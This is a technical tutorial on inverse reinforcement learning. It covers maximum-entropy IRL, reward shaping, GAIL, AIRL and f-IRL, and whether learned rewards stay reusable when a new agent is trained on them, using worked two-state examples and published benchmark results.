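# Reusing rewards learned from demonstrations: retraining, transfer to new tasks, and help with hard exploration

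## Rewards, demonstrations and three ways to reuse a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations of an expert's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or step, high for good ones and low for bad ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. In IRL, the algorithm starts with recordings of expert behaviour, such as a driver's or a robot operator's, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would score well.

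People usually want the rule so that they can reuse it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight. They then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres. How far such reuse can go is an open and mostly experimental question.

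### Reinforcement learning in a small room

A robot moves around a square room of seven by seven cells. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and its goal is the top-right corner. The cell it occupies is its *state*, s. Its *actions*, a, are one step up, down, left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action; on a slippery floor, they would give probabilities for several next states. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

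The *reward*, r, is 1 for entering the goal, which ends the trip, and 0 for every other step. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come late, and the *return* is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The shortest route here takes 12 moves, so with γ = 0.95 its return is 0.95¹¹, about 0.57. A 30-move route has a return of about 0.23. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

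Much of the work on learned rewards uses a variant, entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which also pays the agent for acting randomly. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, write the objective as

maximise over π: Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy in the current state. It is zero if the robot always takes the same action there, and log 4, about 1.39, if all four actions are equally likely. The entropy temperature α sets how heavily the objective weights entropy, and as α goes to zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one. The bonus is useful because it makes the agent explore more during training and spread its choices over equally good routes, where an ordinary agent might settle on one.

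The bonus can also outweigh the task reward. With α = 0.1, a fully random step in the room earns a bonus of about 0.14, and moving randomly forever earns a discounted total of about 2.8. An agent next to the goal then does better to stay out, because reaching the goal earns only 1 and ends the episode. So α has to fit the scale of the reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm of that name, states that one can drop α and divide the reward by it instead. Multiplying a reward by ten therefore has the same effect on the best policy as cutting α to a tenth.

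Two training algorithms recur in the experiments. Soft actor-critic (SAC) optimises the entropy-regularised objective with one network that chooses actions and another that estimates how good they are, and it learns from both stored experience and fresh trials. Haarnoja and colleagues added a procedure that adjusts α during training to hold the policy's average entropy at a target, and *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes such tuning as a key advance. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), compares the new and old probability of each action and removes any gain from pushing their ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Neither algorithm is best for every task, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, list SAC as a usual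 choice for simulated walking and PPO for the game Dota 2 and for training language models on human feedback.

### From behaviour back to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the first IRL algorithms. It framed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The inputs are now usually defined as a Markov decision process without its reward function and a set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The output is the reward function that best explains the trajectories.

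"Best" needs a definition, because many rewards explain the same behaviour; a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Real experts also make mistakes, and then it can happen that no sensible reward makes the recordings exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered both difficulties with a probability model. If R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory τ, the expert produces τ with probability

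P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes become improbable instead of impossible.

The maximum-entropy model compares whole trajectories. If three equally good roads lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch, it gives each road a third of the traffic. A model that applies the exponential rule separately at each junction gives the separate road half the traffic and the other two a quarter each.

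The algorithm then fits the reward iteratively, starting from a guess. At each step, it computes the policy that is optimal for the current reward under the entropy-regularised objective and compares how often that policy and the expert visit each state. It raises the reward of states the expert visits more often and lowers the reward of states the policy visits more often, repeating until the frequencies match. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient for the weights is the expert's average feature counts minus the policy's.

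Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, an agent that maximises reward plus entropy at α = 1 generates exactly the exponential distribution above. Their version discounts the rewards in R.

The match fails when the dynamics are random. In one example, a safe path leads to an outcome worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the same outcome half the time and otherwise yields −100. The simple formula treats the coin flip as a small penalty of log 2, as though the agent could choose the lucky result, so it can predict that the agent will take the shortcut, even though its expected value is about −50. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, corrects this by conditioning each action only on what the agent can know at that moment. However, the approximations that scale to large problems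 mostly assume deterministic dynamics again.

### The portability hypothesis

Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, give a reason to infer a reward instead of copying the expert's actions directly. They call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the room, a policy needs an instruction for each of 49 cells, while the reward only has to be defined as 1 at the goal. If a wall is built across the middle with a gap at one end, a robot following the old instructions will run into it. The reward still marks the goal, so an agent trained on it afresh will find the gap.

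Arora and Doshi trace the argument to a 1998 paper by Russell. They argue that even a small change, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a policy useless, with no straightforward way to fix it, while the reward still applies unchanged or only needs to be extended to the new states. The same argument motivates current work. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) starts with drivers recorded on a closed test track and a controller that must work on city streets. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a copied policy, which is tied to the dynamics it came from, with a reward that can transfer "in principle".

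That qualifier is needed because the argument holds for the *true* reward, and IRL produces only an estimate. Suppose a learned reward gives +1 at the goal and −1 for every cell off the expert's usual route. It explains the demonstrations as well as the one-line reward does. But if a wall blocks the route, any long detour loses more reward than the goal provides, so the best an agent can do is stand still in front of the wall. Because this reward encodes the route as well as the goal, it transfers no better than the policy. The portability of learned rewards is therefore a hypothesis that has to be tested for each method.

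The work that introduced the maximum-entropy method gave early evidence that one learned reward can serve many destinations. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers over more than 100,000 miles in and around Pittsburgh, and fitted a single reward over road types, speeds, lanes and turns for all destinations. They used a fifth of the usable trips for fitting and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, against 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route and 77.3% for a junction-by-junction IRL model. The test was mild, because the streets and drivers stayed the same and nobody trained a new agent on the learned reward.

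### Changing a reward without changing the best policy

Some differences between two rewards are harmless, and one family of them matters throughout this subject. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add to the reward of every step from s to s' the term

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it always preserves the set of optimal policies, a result that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) takes as its starting point. The proof takes a few lines. Along any trajectory of T steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

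[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, Φ is bounded and the trajectory never ends, the first part goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The entropy bonus does not involve Φ, so the result also holds for entropy-regularised agents.

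If episodes end, Φ must be zero in the final state. When an episode instead stops after a fixed number of steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return. Because this term depends on where the agent ends up, the guarantee no longer holds.

A cruder way to help the robot in the room is to add a bonus of 0.2 for every step that brings it closer to the goal. From the cell next to the goal, going in then earns 1.2, but moving away and back forever earns about 1.95, so the best policy never finishes. If the shaping term is used instead, with Φ set to −0.2 times the number of steps left to the goal, going in still earns 1.2, but moving away and back forever earns only 0.2. The difference is exactly 1, the same as without any bonus or shaping.

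The lecture notes *Inverse RL* add that potential-based terms are the only additions that are safe in this sense under all possible dynamics. Shaping can still change the course of learning. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a learner gains the same advantage by using Φ as its initial estimate of how good each state is. How much a shaping term helps therefore depends on how good that estimate is.

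### Why exploration can be hard

A head start helps because learners may never find an optimal policy even when one exists. Sun and van der Schaar describe reinforcement learning as discovering successful actions and then repeating them, but a learner that hasn't yet succeeded has nothing to repeat. In the empty room, a robot that moves at random reaches the goal by a shortest route about once in 18,000 tries. Until it gets there by some route, every return is zero and training has no basis for preferring one action to another. This is the problem of *sparse* rewards. Go is the standard example, because winning is well defined but random play almost never beats a competent opponent. The systems that first mastered such games started from records of human play.

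Decoy goals make the problem worse. If each of the two remaining corners of the room holds a reward of 0.1 and also ends the trip, a direct trip to one of these decoys earns about 0.08, a seventh of what the real goal yields. But a robot moving at random walks straight to a decoy about once in 2,000 tries, nine times as often as it takes a shortest route to the goal, so its first reward will probably come from a decoy. Training then makes it go to that decoy more often, and it explores the rest of the room less and less.

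The small room is a simplified copy of a test in *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), which placed a point in a continuous room six units wide. The point can move at most one unit in each direction per move and has 30 moves per episode, so it can reach the far corner in six diagonal moves. The goal is a patch 0.05 units on a side, 1/14,400 of the floor, and decoy patches of the same size in two other corners give a reward of 0.1. SAC always settled on a decoy, even though its first 100 of 270 training episodes were entirely random and its objective rewards randomness throughout. The setting is artificial and was built to be difficult, but the failure does not depend on any flaw in the task reward, which is ten times higher at the goal than at a decoy.

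### Three uses for a learned reward

*Retraining in the same environment* is the least demanding use. The experimenter freezes the learned reward, discards the policy that came with it, trains a newly initialised agent on the reward alone, and scores that agent by the true reward or by task success. Discarding the old policy matters because many IRL methods update the reward and policy together, so a good final policy may have learned its behaviour from a sequence of rewards that no longer exists. Some methods yield no reusable reward at all. Ni and colleagues call a reward *stationary* if an agent trained on it from scratch, to convergence, matches the expert. The test also depends on the temperature α. Hao and colleagues measure the learned reward in units of the expert's assumed temperature, so a new agent with a different α in effect receives a rescaled reward.

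*Retraining in a changed environment or task* directly tests the portability hypothesis. The reward comes from a source environment, and the new agent learns in a target environment with different dynamics or a different layout or goal. Ni and colleagues, for example, learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forward, then used that reward to train an ant with two shrunken, disabled legs.

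Scoring takes some care here. Arora and Doshi point out that two rewards can look different and produce identical behaviour, while two policies can differ in a single state and that state may decide the whole task. They recommend comparing returns under the true reward. Villin and colleagues do this across a whole set P of possible dynamics and keep the worst case:

max over P of [ best value achievable in P − value in P of the policy trained on the learned reward ]

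Both values are calculated from the true reward and, in this paper, include the entropy bonus. The score can be calculated only when the true reward is known, which in practice mostly means in simulators.

In *use as a prior beside a task reward*, the new task has its own reward, perhaps a sparse one with decoys, and the experimenter adds the learned reward, multiplied by a prior weight λ, to guide the search. The learned reward only has to lead the agent to parts of the environment where the task reward can guide it instead. It no longer has to define success, so a reward that fails the retraining tests might still be useful as a prior. The danger is also different, because a prior with too much weight can become a decoy itself. Adding the prior in potential-based form removes that danger for the optimal policy, under the conditions of the proof above, but doesn't guarantee that a learner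 will reach that policy in the time it has.

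## How a learned reward becomes reusable, or fails to

What a learned reward still contains at the end of training depends on how the training loop builds it. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016), adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2017) and f-IRL (2020) cover the range of ways to build it. All three compare the expert's behaviour with the agent's and can do so with a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell the two apart, but they use the comparison differently.

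A world with one decision is enough to see how. The agent moves to state X or state Y, and the episode ends. The expert goes to X 90% of the time and to Y 10% of the time, while the untrained agent goes to each half the time. Under the entropy-regularised objective, the best policy chooses between them with the odds

P(X) / P(Y) = exp( (r(X) − r(Y)) / α )

so only the gap between the two rewards matters. With α = 1, a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, produces the expert's odds of nine to one. A learned reward is reusable in this world if it still has that gap when training stops.

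### GAIL: the comparison is the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned why imitation should involve a reward. Classic IRL solves a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, which takes a lot of computation, and researchers often judged the result by the policy anyway. The paper's analysis uses the *occupancy measure*, ρ(s, a), which is how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon proved that if IRL puts no penalty on the reward, running reinforcement learning on its output yields exactly the expert's occupancy measure. In this matching problem, the policy is the unknown and the rewards are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that enforce the match, so one can search for the policy directly.

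GAIL does this with a game between the policy and a discriminator D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round and speak of costs.) Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Change D by one gradient step to increase E_expert[log D] + E_agent[log(1 − D)].
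3. Change the policy by one step to increase its return under the reward −log(1 − D).

The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far one update can move the policy. GAIL worked well as an imitation method. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried, while policies trained by supervised learning to copy the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

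For a fixed policy π, the best possible discriminator is

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

where ρ_E belongs to the expert. Its log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), equal log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, stresses that this ratio is not a reward, because half of it describes the current policy. The dependence persists in newer work on the same family. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better functions that turn the discriminator's log-odds into rewards, but whatever function the search finds, its input still moves with the policy.

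In the two-state world, one can freeze the best discriminator at different points of training, use its log-odds as a reward, and work out what a new agent with α = 1 would learn from it.

| Share of visits to X by the agent in training | D(X) | D(Y) | Reward gap, X minus Y | Share of visits to X by a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 79% |
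| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 | −0.75 | 32% |

The discriminator becomes a worse reward as the policy improves. The first row is perfect only because the untrained agent visits X and Y equally often, so the ratio reflects only the expert's preferences. When the policy matches the expert exactly, D is 0.5 everywhere, and a new agent splits its visits evenly. If the policy overshoots, D gives Y the higher reward, which corrects that policy but is wrong for a new one. Using log-odds makes no difference at an exact match, because any function of a constant D is also constant, including GAIL's own −log(1 − D).

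In practice, discriminators are trained on limited data and rarely become perfectly flat, and researchers have trained new agents with frozen GAIL discriminators. The calculation shows only that nothing in the algorithm prevents the reward from becoming flat.

### AIRL: taking the policy out of the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the flat discriminator as their reason for rejecting GAIL's as a reward. They kept the game and changed the classifier's form:

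D(s, a, s') = exp F(s, a, s') / ( exp F(s, a, s') + π(a|s) )

F(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Training the discriminator updates only the networks g and h. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The original paper writes f for F.

Kang derives the form from the maximum-entropy model. Suppose the expert produces a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total F, multiplied by the probabilities in the dynamics. The agent produces it with the product of its own action probabilities, multiplied by the same dynamics. In the logarithm of the ratio the dynamics cancel, which leaves a sum over steps of F − log π(a|s), and the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal that sum up to a constant. Chelsea Finn and colleagues had proposed a discriminator for whole trajectories on this basis in 2016. When Fu and colleagues implemented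 it, it learned very poorly because its estimates varied too much from sample to sample. AIRL uses the contribution of a single step instead:

log( D / (1 − D) ) = F(s, a, s') − log π(a|s)

Kang calls this a local substitute because a true single-step classifier would have to account for every history that could lead to the step.

The loop resembles GAIL's. The algorithm runs the policy, trains D to separate expert steps from agent steps, and improves the policy with F − log π as its reward. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the last step is ordinary entropy-regularised learning on F with α = 1.

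The policy is a separate term in the formula, so F does not have to account for it. When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but that now requires exp F = π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. In the two-state world, F is ln 0.9, or −0.11, for the move to X and ln 0.1, or −2.30, for the move to Y, a gap of 2.2. F therefore still encodes the expert's preference for X, even though AIRL's discriminator is constant, like GAIL's.

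In longer tasks, log π_E(a|s) is the expert's *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the overall value of the state. A new agent can learn from it in the same environment, but the scores it gives depend on how the expert acts there. AIRL therefore splits F into two terms, g and γh(s') − h(s). The second has the potential-based form from the previous section and is meant to absorb the value of being in a state, leaving in g only what should carry over to other environments. Later theorems on state-only rewards address whether the data determine this split. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the structured discriminator as the step from imitation to a portable reward, and Sun and van der Schaar likewise list AIRL among the methods with a learned reward model and GAIL among those without one.

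Random dynamics can prevent AIRL from reaching its ideal end point, where D equals 0.5 on every step. Kang points out that the expert's log π_E(a|s) depends only on the state and the action, whereas F includes h(s') and so also depends on the random next state. In general, no choice of g and h can then make the two equal on every step.

### f-IRL: the comparison corrects the reward

Ni and colleagues work with *state densities*: ρ_E(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s, and ρ_θ(s) is the share for an agent that is optimal, with its entropy bonus, for a reward r_θ. The reward is a network with parameters θ and depends on the state alone. The loss is an *f-divergence*, a measure of the difference between the densities:

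L_f(θ) = ∫ f( ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s) ) ρ_θ(s) ds

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and different choices of f give different familiar measures. The difficulty is that θ affects the loss only indirectly, through the behaviour of an agent that has fully adapted to the reward. The paper's main result, Theorem 4.1, gives the gradient all the same:

∇_θ L_f(θ) = (1 / αT) · cov_τ( Σₜ h_f( ρ_E(sₜ) / ρ_θ(sₜ) ), Σₜ ∇_θ r_θ(sₜ) )

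with h_f(u) = f(u) − u f'(u). T is the number of steps, both sums run over the states of one trajectory τ, and the covariance runs over the trajectories of the optimal agent. The function h_f has nothing to do with AIRL's h.

The proof starts from the exponential formula for trajectories. If the reward of one state rises slightly, trajectories that often visit that state become more probable and the others become less probable. The density of any state s therefore changes by the covariance between visits to s and visits to the state whose reward rose, divided by αT. If agents usually pass through a doorway on the way to a table, raising the reward at the table also increases visits to the doorway. The chain rule then combines these changes, weighting each state by h_f. Like the exponential formula, the theorem is restricted to deterministic dynamics.

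At the start of the two-state example, the ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for X and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for Y. Treating the two rewards as the parameters, with α = 1 and T = 1, the three divergences in the paper give these gradients:

| Divergence | f(u) | h_f(u) | h_f at X | h_f at Y | Gradient for r(X) | Gradient for r(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | −u | −1.80 | −0.20 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
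| Reverse KL | −log u | 1 − log u | 0.41 | 2.61 | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) | −log(1 + u) | −1.03 | −0.18 | −0.21 | +0.21 |

(For Jensen-Shannon, h_f omits a constant that has no effect on a covariance.)

For forward KL, the average of h_f over the agent's visits is −1. Its covariance with visits to X is 0.5 × (−1.8) − 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4, and the same calculation for Y gives +0.4. Gradient descent moves against these gradients, so a step size of 1 raises r(X) by 0.4 and lowers r(Y) by 0.4. The gap between the two rewards is then 0.8, and an agent that adapts fully to it visits X 69% of the time. The next gradient for X is smaller, at −0.21. The updates shrink towards zero as the agent approaches 90%, and the gap settles at ln 9. A new agent trained on that frozen reward with α = 1 also visits X 90% of the time.

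All three divergences have the same solution when an exact match is possible. When it is not, forward KL penalises the agent most for neglecting places the expert visits, and reverse KL for visiting places the expert avoids. Consistent with this, Ni and colleagues found that the rewards for a simple goal-reaching task had broader coverage under forward KL and were more concentrated under reverse KL. Reverse KL also lets a designer describe the desired behaviour by relative preferences that need not sum to one, because multiplying ρ_E by a constant only adds a constant to h_f, and that constant drops out of the covariance.

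The full algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward with an entropy-regularised method, here SAC, and collect its trajectories.
2. Estimate ρ_E/ρ_θ. If the expert's density is known, fit a density model to the agent's states. If only demonstrations are available, train a discriminator D(s) on states and use D/(1 − D).
3. Compute the gradient from the theorem and move the reward's parameters one step against it.

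f-IRL may contain the same kind of classifier as GAIL, and at a perfect match that classifier is just as flat. But the agent's reward comes from a separate network, which accumulates corrections based on the remaining error the classifier measures. Once the error is zero, the corrections stop, and the gap of 2.2 stays in the reward network.

### A game and a two-level problem

Ni and colleagues use this difference to sort imitation methods into two classes. Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL solve a *two-level* optimisation problem:

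minimise over r: L(r, π_r), where π_r is the best policy for r

GAIL solves a *minimax game*:

minimise over π: max over D of V(D, π)

where V is the discriminator's objective from step 2 of GAIL.

In the two-level problem, each candidate reward r determines a policy π_r, the one an agent would learn from r, and the loss applies to that policy. If the loss reaches its minimum because π_r matches the expert, the reward is stationary almost by definition, because training a new agent on it solves the same inner problem again. This could still fail if several policies were optimal, but the entropy bonus makes the optimum unique.

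In the game, the order is reversed. The discriminator is the best response to one particular policy, and the solution guarantees something only about that policy. It doesn't guarantee that an agent trained from scratch on the final discriminator would learn that policy. If the policy copies the expert perfectly, the best discriminator is a constant.

The two formulas are less distinct than they look. A minimax game is formally a two-level problem in which both levels share one objective with opposite signs, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes adversarial methods as another kind of two-level optimisation. An entropy bonus can also give GAIL a reward that is reusable in a limited sense. If the policy in the two-state game receives this bonus with weight 1, on top of −log(1 − D), the game settles with the agent visiting X about 65% of the time. The discriminator's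 reward then differs by 0.62 between the two states, and a new agent trained on it with the same bonus would also reach 65%. The reward is stationary, but the resulting policy is much more random than the expert's. Ho and Ermon's general theorem covers this case. In their experiments, however, they switched the bonus off on every task except reaching with a robot arm, where its weight was 0.001, so GAIL as they ran it was close to the game without the bonus.

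AIRL belongs to the two-level class in Ni and colleagues' scheme because its policy is supposed to be optimal for F. But it trains like a game, with alternating updates to the discriminator and policy. Ni and colleagues object to this combination.

### Is AIRL's gradient biased?

When maximum-entropy IRL compares the expert with the agent, the expensive part is the agent's side, an average over the behaviour of a policy that is optimal for the current reward. AIRL approximates that average by *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a convenient source and reweights them to represent another. The source here is an equal mixture of expert data and the current policy's data, and AIRL's discriminator in effect gives each sample the weight

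exp F / ( ½ exp F + ½ π(a|s) )

Fu and colleagues argue that this is the correct weight once the policy is optimal for the current reward. Ni and colleagues reply that the argument holds only if exp F, the current policy, the optimal policy for F and the estimate of the expert's policy all agree, which happens only when training has already succeeded. They conclude that the gradient is biased before then, and that AIRL may be optimising something other than the maximum-entropy objective.

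That condition is stricter than necessary. For deterministic dynamics without discounting, Gleave and Toyer prove that minimising the discriminator's loss is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL if F is already the advantage function for some reward and π is optimal for that reward. The policy need not match the expert. They add that this does not prove that AIRL converges, but it helps explain why AIRL often works.

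The two-state world shows both sides of the dispute. The agent splits its visits evenly, and the maximum-entropy gradient, this time in the direction that improves the fit, is +0.4 for X and −0.4 for Y. If F is ln 0.5 for both moves, it is a proper advantage function, and AIRL's gradient is +0.2 and −0.2, which is the right direction but half the size. If F is zero for both moves, the evenly split policy is still optimal, but F is no longer an advantage function. AIRL's gradient is then −0.03 and −0.30, so it lowers both values when it should raise X's. This bias is mild here because the gap still widens in favour of X.

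A related problem appears if the discriminator trains to convergence while the policy still differs from the expert. An unrestricted F must then satisfy

exp F(s, a) = π_E(a|s) · ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)

The first factor is the expert's policy, as intended. The second is the ratio of how often the expert and the current agent visit the state, and it depends on the agent's policy in the same way as the ratio that makes GAIL's discriminator unusable. It equals 1 in the two-state world, where the expert and the agent decide from the same starting point, and elsewhere once their policies match. If training stops before then, some of the ratio remains in the frozen reward. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats a different reading of AIRL, that it minimises the reverse KL divergence between the agent's and the expert's state-action densities. Ni and colleagues dispute that reading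 using an equivalent formula (theirs omits the exponential on the left). If F contained the ratio, it could not be a stationary reward.

Other analyses are more favourable to the adversarial approach. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also notes that the match with maximum-entropy IRL assumes a solved inner problem, but it then derives AIRL as an instance of a method that involves no game. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites 2023 work showing that, with enough data, a logistic discriminator automatically picks out the most informative differences between real and simulated behaviour. Both arguments give some reason to trust a run that reaches the optimum, though neither removes the bias before that point.

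The objection also applies in part to f-IRL. When the agent is still far from the expert, its trajectories contain little information about what to change, and Ni and colleagues found that the exact gradient led to slow learning. When demonstrations are available, they therefore compute the covariance over an equal mixture of agent and expert trajectories, ten of each in their benchmark runs. They acknowledge that this gradient is biased until the two distributions match. After each reward update, they also train the previous SAC networks for only ten more episodes instead of solving the inner problem. Both algorithms thus rely on reaching the end point, where the approximations become exact. f-IRL is still a simpler way to learn a state-only reward, with no second network for shaping and no action probabilities in the formula. Retraining experiments can test whether that yields better rewards.

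Recent work has tried to make reward updates more reliable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) attributes unreliable reward recovery to the instability of adversarial training. It also argues that non-adversarial methods are sensitive to optimisation errors because they have no principled limit on the size of a reward update. Its method minimises a simpler bound on the loss at each step to find a reward change that can be trusted, similar to what TRPO does for policies.

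A more radical option is to leave the agent out of reward learning altogether. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes score-matching motion priors, which start from a diffusion model trained on short sequences of expert actions. To score an agent's sequence, the method adds random noise to it and uses the frozen model to predict the noise. A small prediction error means that the sequence resembles the expert's, and the method converts the error into a bounded reward. Because there is no discriminator to retrain as the policy changes, the reward cannot become constant as the agent improves. Like AIRL's ideal F, the reward measures how expert-like an action is, but it is not log π_E, and an agent trained on it alone is not guaranteed to reproduce the expert. The method uses it alongside a task reward, where that guarantee matters less.

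### The reward carries its temperature with it

Even a stationary reward reproduces the expert only at the right entropy temperature. In the two-state world, if training at α = 1 produces a gap of 2.2 and a new agent uses α = 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, and the agent visits X about 99% of the time. With α = 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the agent visits X 75% of the time.

Such mismatches are easy to create by accident. AIRL's formula implies α = 1. Ni and colleagues used α = 1 when matching densities with a simulated arm, but 0.2 for their walking robots. In the two-state world, f-IRL at α = 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.44, and a new agent with α = 1 would visit X 61% of the time. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the reward was bad, although dividing it by 0.2 would fix it.

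Whether a lower temperature does harm depends on why the expert sometimes chooses Y. If those choices are mistakes, the agent at 99% does better than the expert under the true reward, so it will score higher on return. If the expert is a guard who deliberately checks Y on one round in ten, the same agent skips most of the checks, which are part of the job. Only a comparison of behaviour, or a true reward that values the checks, would reveal this failure.

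With SAC's automatic temperature tuning, multiplying the learned reward by a constant no longer affects the final policy, because α adjusts to compensate. The policy depends instead on the entropy target. In the two-state world, any positive gap leads to 90% visits to X if the target is the expert's entropy, about 0.33. A higher target makes the agent visit Y too often, and a lower one too rarely, however accurate the reward is.

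## Training a new agent from scratch on a frozen reward

In the two-state world, a short calculation shows what behaviour a frozen reward would produce. In larger environments, researchers have to train an agent to find out. They freeze the learned reward, train a newly initialised agent on it alone, and score that agent by the true reward or by task success. The new agent doesn't get the demonstrations or the old agent's value estimates or stored experience. Researchers need to repeat the test with several random seeds, because two agents trained on the same reward can behave very differently.

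A new agent begins with random movements and has to learn the whole task from the last version of the reward. The first agent trained alongside the reward, so it also learned from earlier versions. For example, a robot may have learned to stand up from an early version and to step forward from a later one, while the last version only had to correct small errors in its stride. Many papers score only this first agent, which takes less work.

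In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to a shortcut that saves computation. Classic IRL algorithms train the agent to completion after every reward update, which is close to testing each reward by retraining. GAIL and AIRL take only a small policy step per update, which requires far less interaction with the environment but doesn't ensure that the final reward can train an agent by itself. On a set of simulated control tasks, Sapora and colleagues found that rewards from conventional methods consistently failed to produce optimal agents on retraining, even in the environment used for the demonstrations.

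*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out that when a new agent scores badly, the reward may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to learn to maximize it. Training another agent on the true reward, with the same algorithm and amount of experience, helps distinguish these causes. *GRACE* (2025), a method in which a language model writes reward functions as code and an evolutionary search improves them, includes this control. On several tasks, PPO agents trained on the recovered code matched PPO agents trained on the true reward, while GAIL failed completely.

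A retrained agent's good score can also mislead, because retraining checks a reward only against behaviour that is possible in the test environment. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network on an expert's moves through a small grid, where the true reward is 1 for covering a green goal block. The network appeared to have learned to output 1 whenever no goal block is visible. The two rules agree in the original grid because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers added a second goal, the network's outputs changed substantially, yet agents trained on them still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. If the grid contained an object that erased all goal blocks, however, an agent trained on this reward would go straight to it.

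### Simulated walkers

Ni and colleagues ran the test on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. They learned each reward from a single expert trajectory, trained a new SAC agent on it to convergence, and divided the agent's true return by the expert's. The new agents' results can be compared with those of the first agents.

| Method and agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
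|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, first agent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, new agent | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, first agent | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new agent | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL, first agent | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL, new agent | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

(The f-IRL figures are means over its three divergences.)

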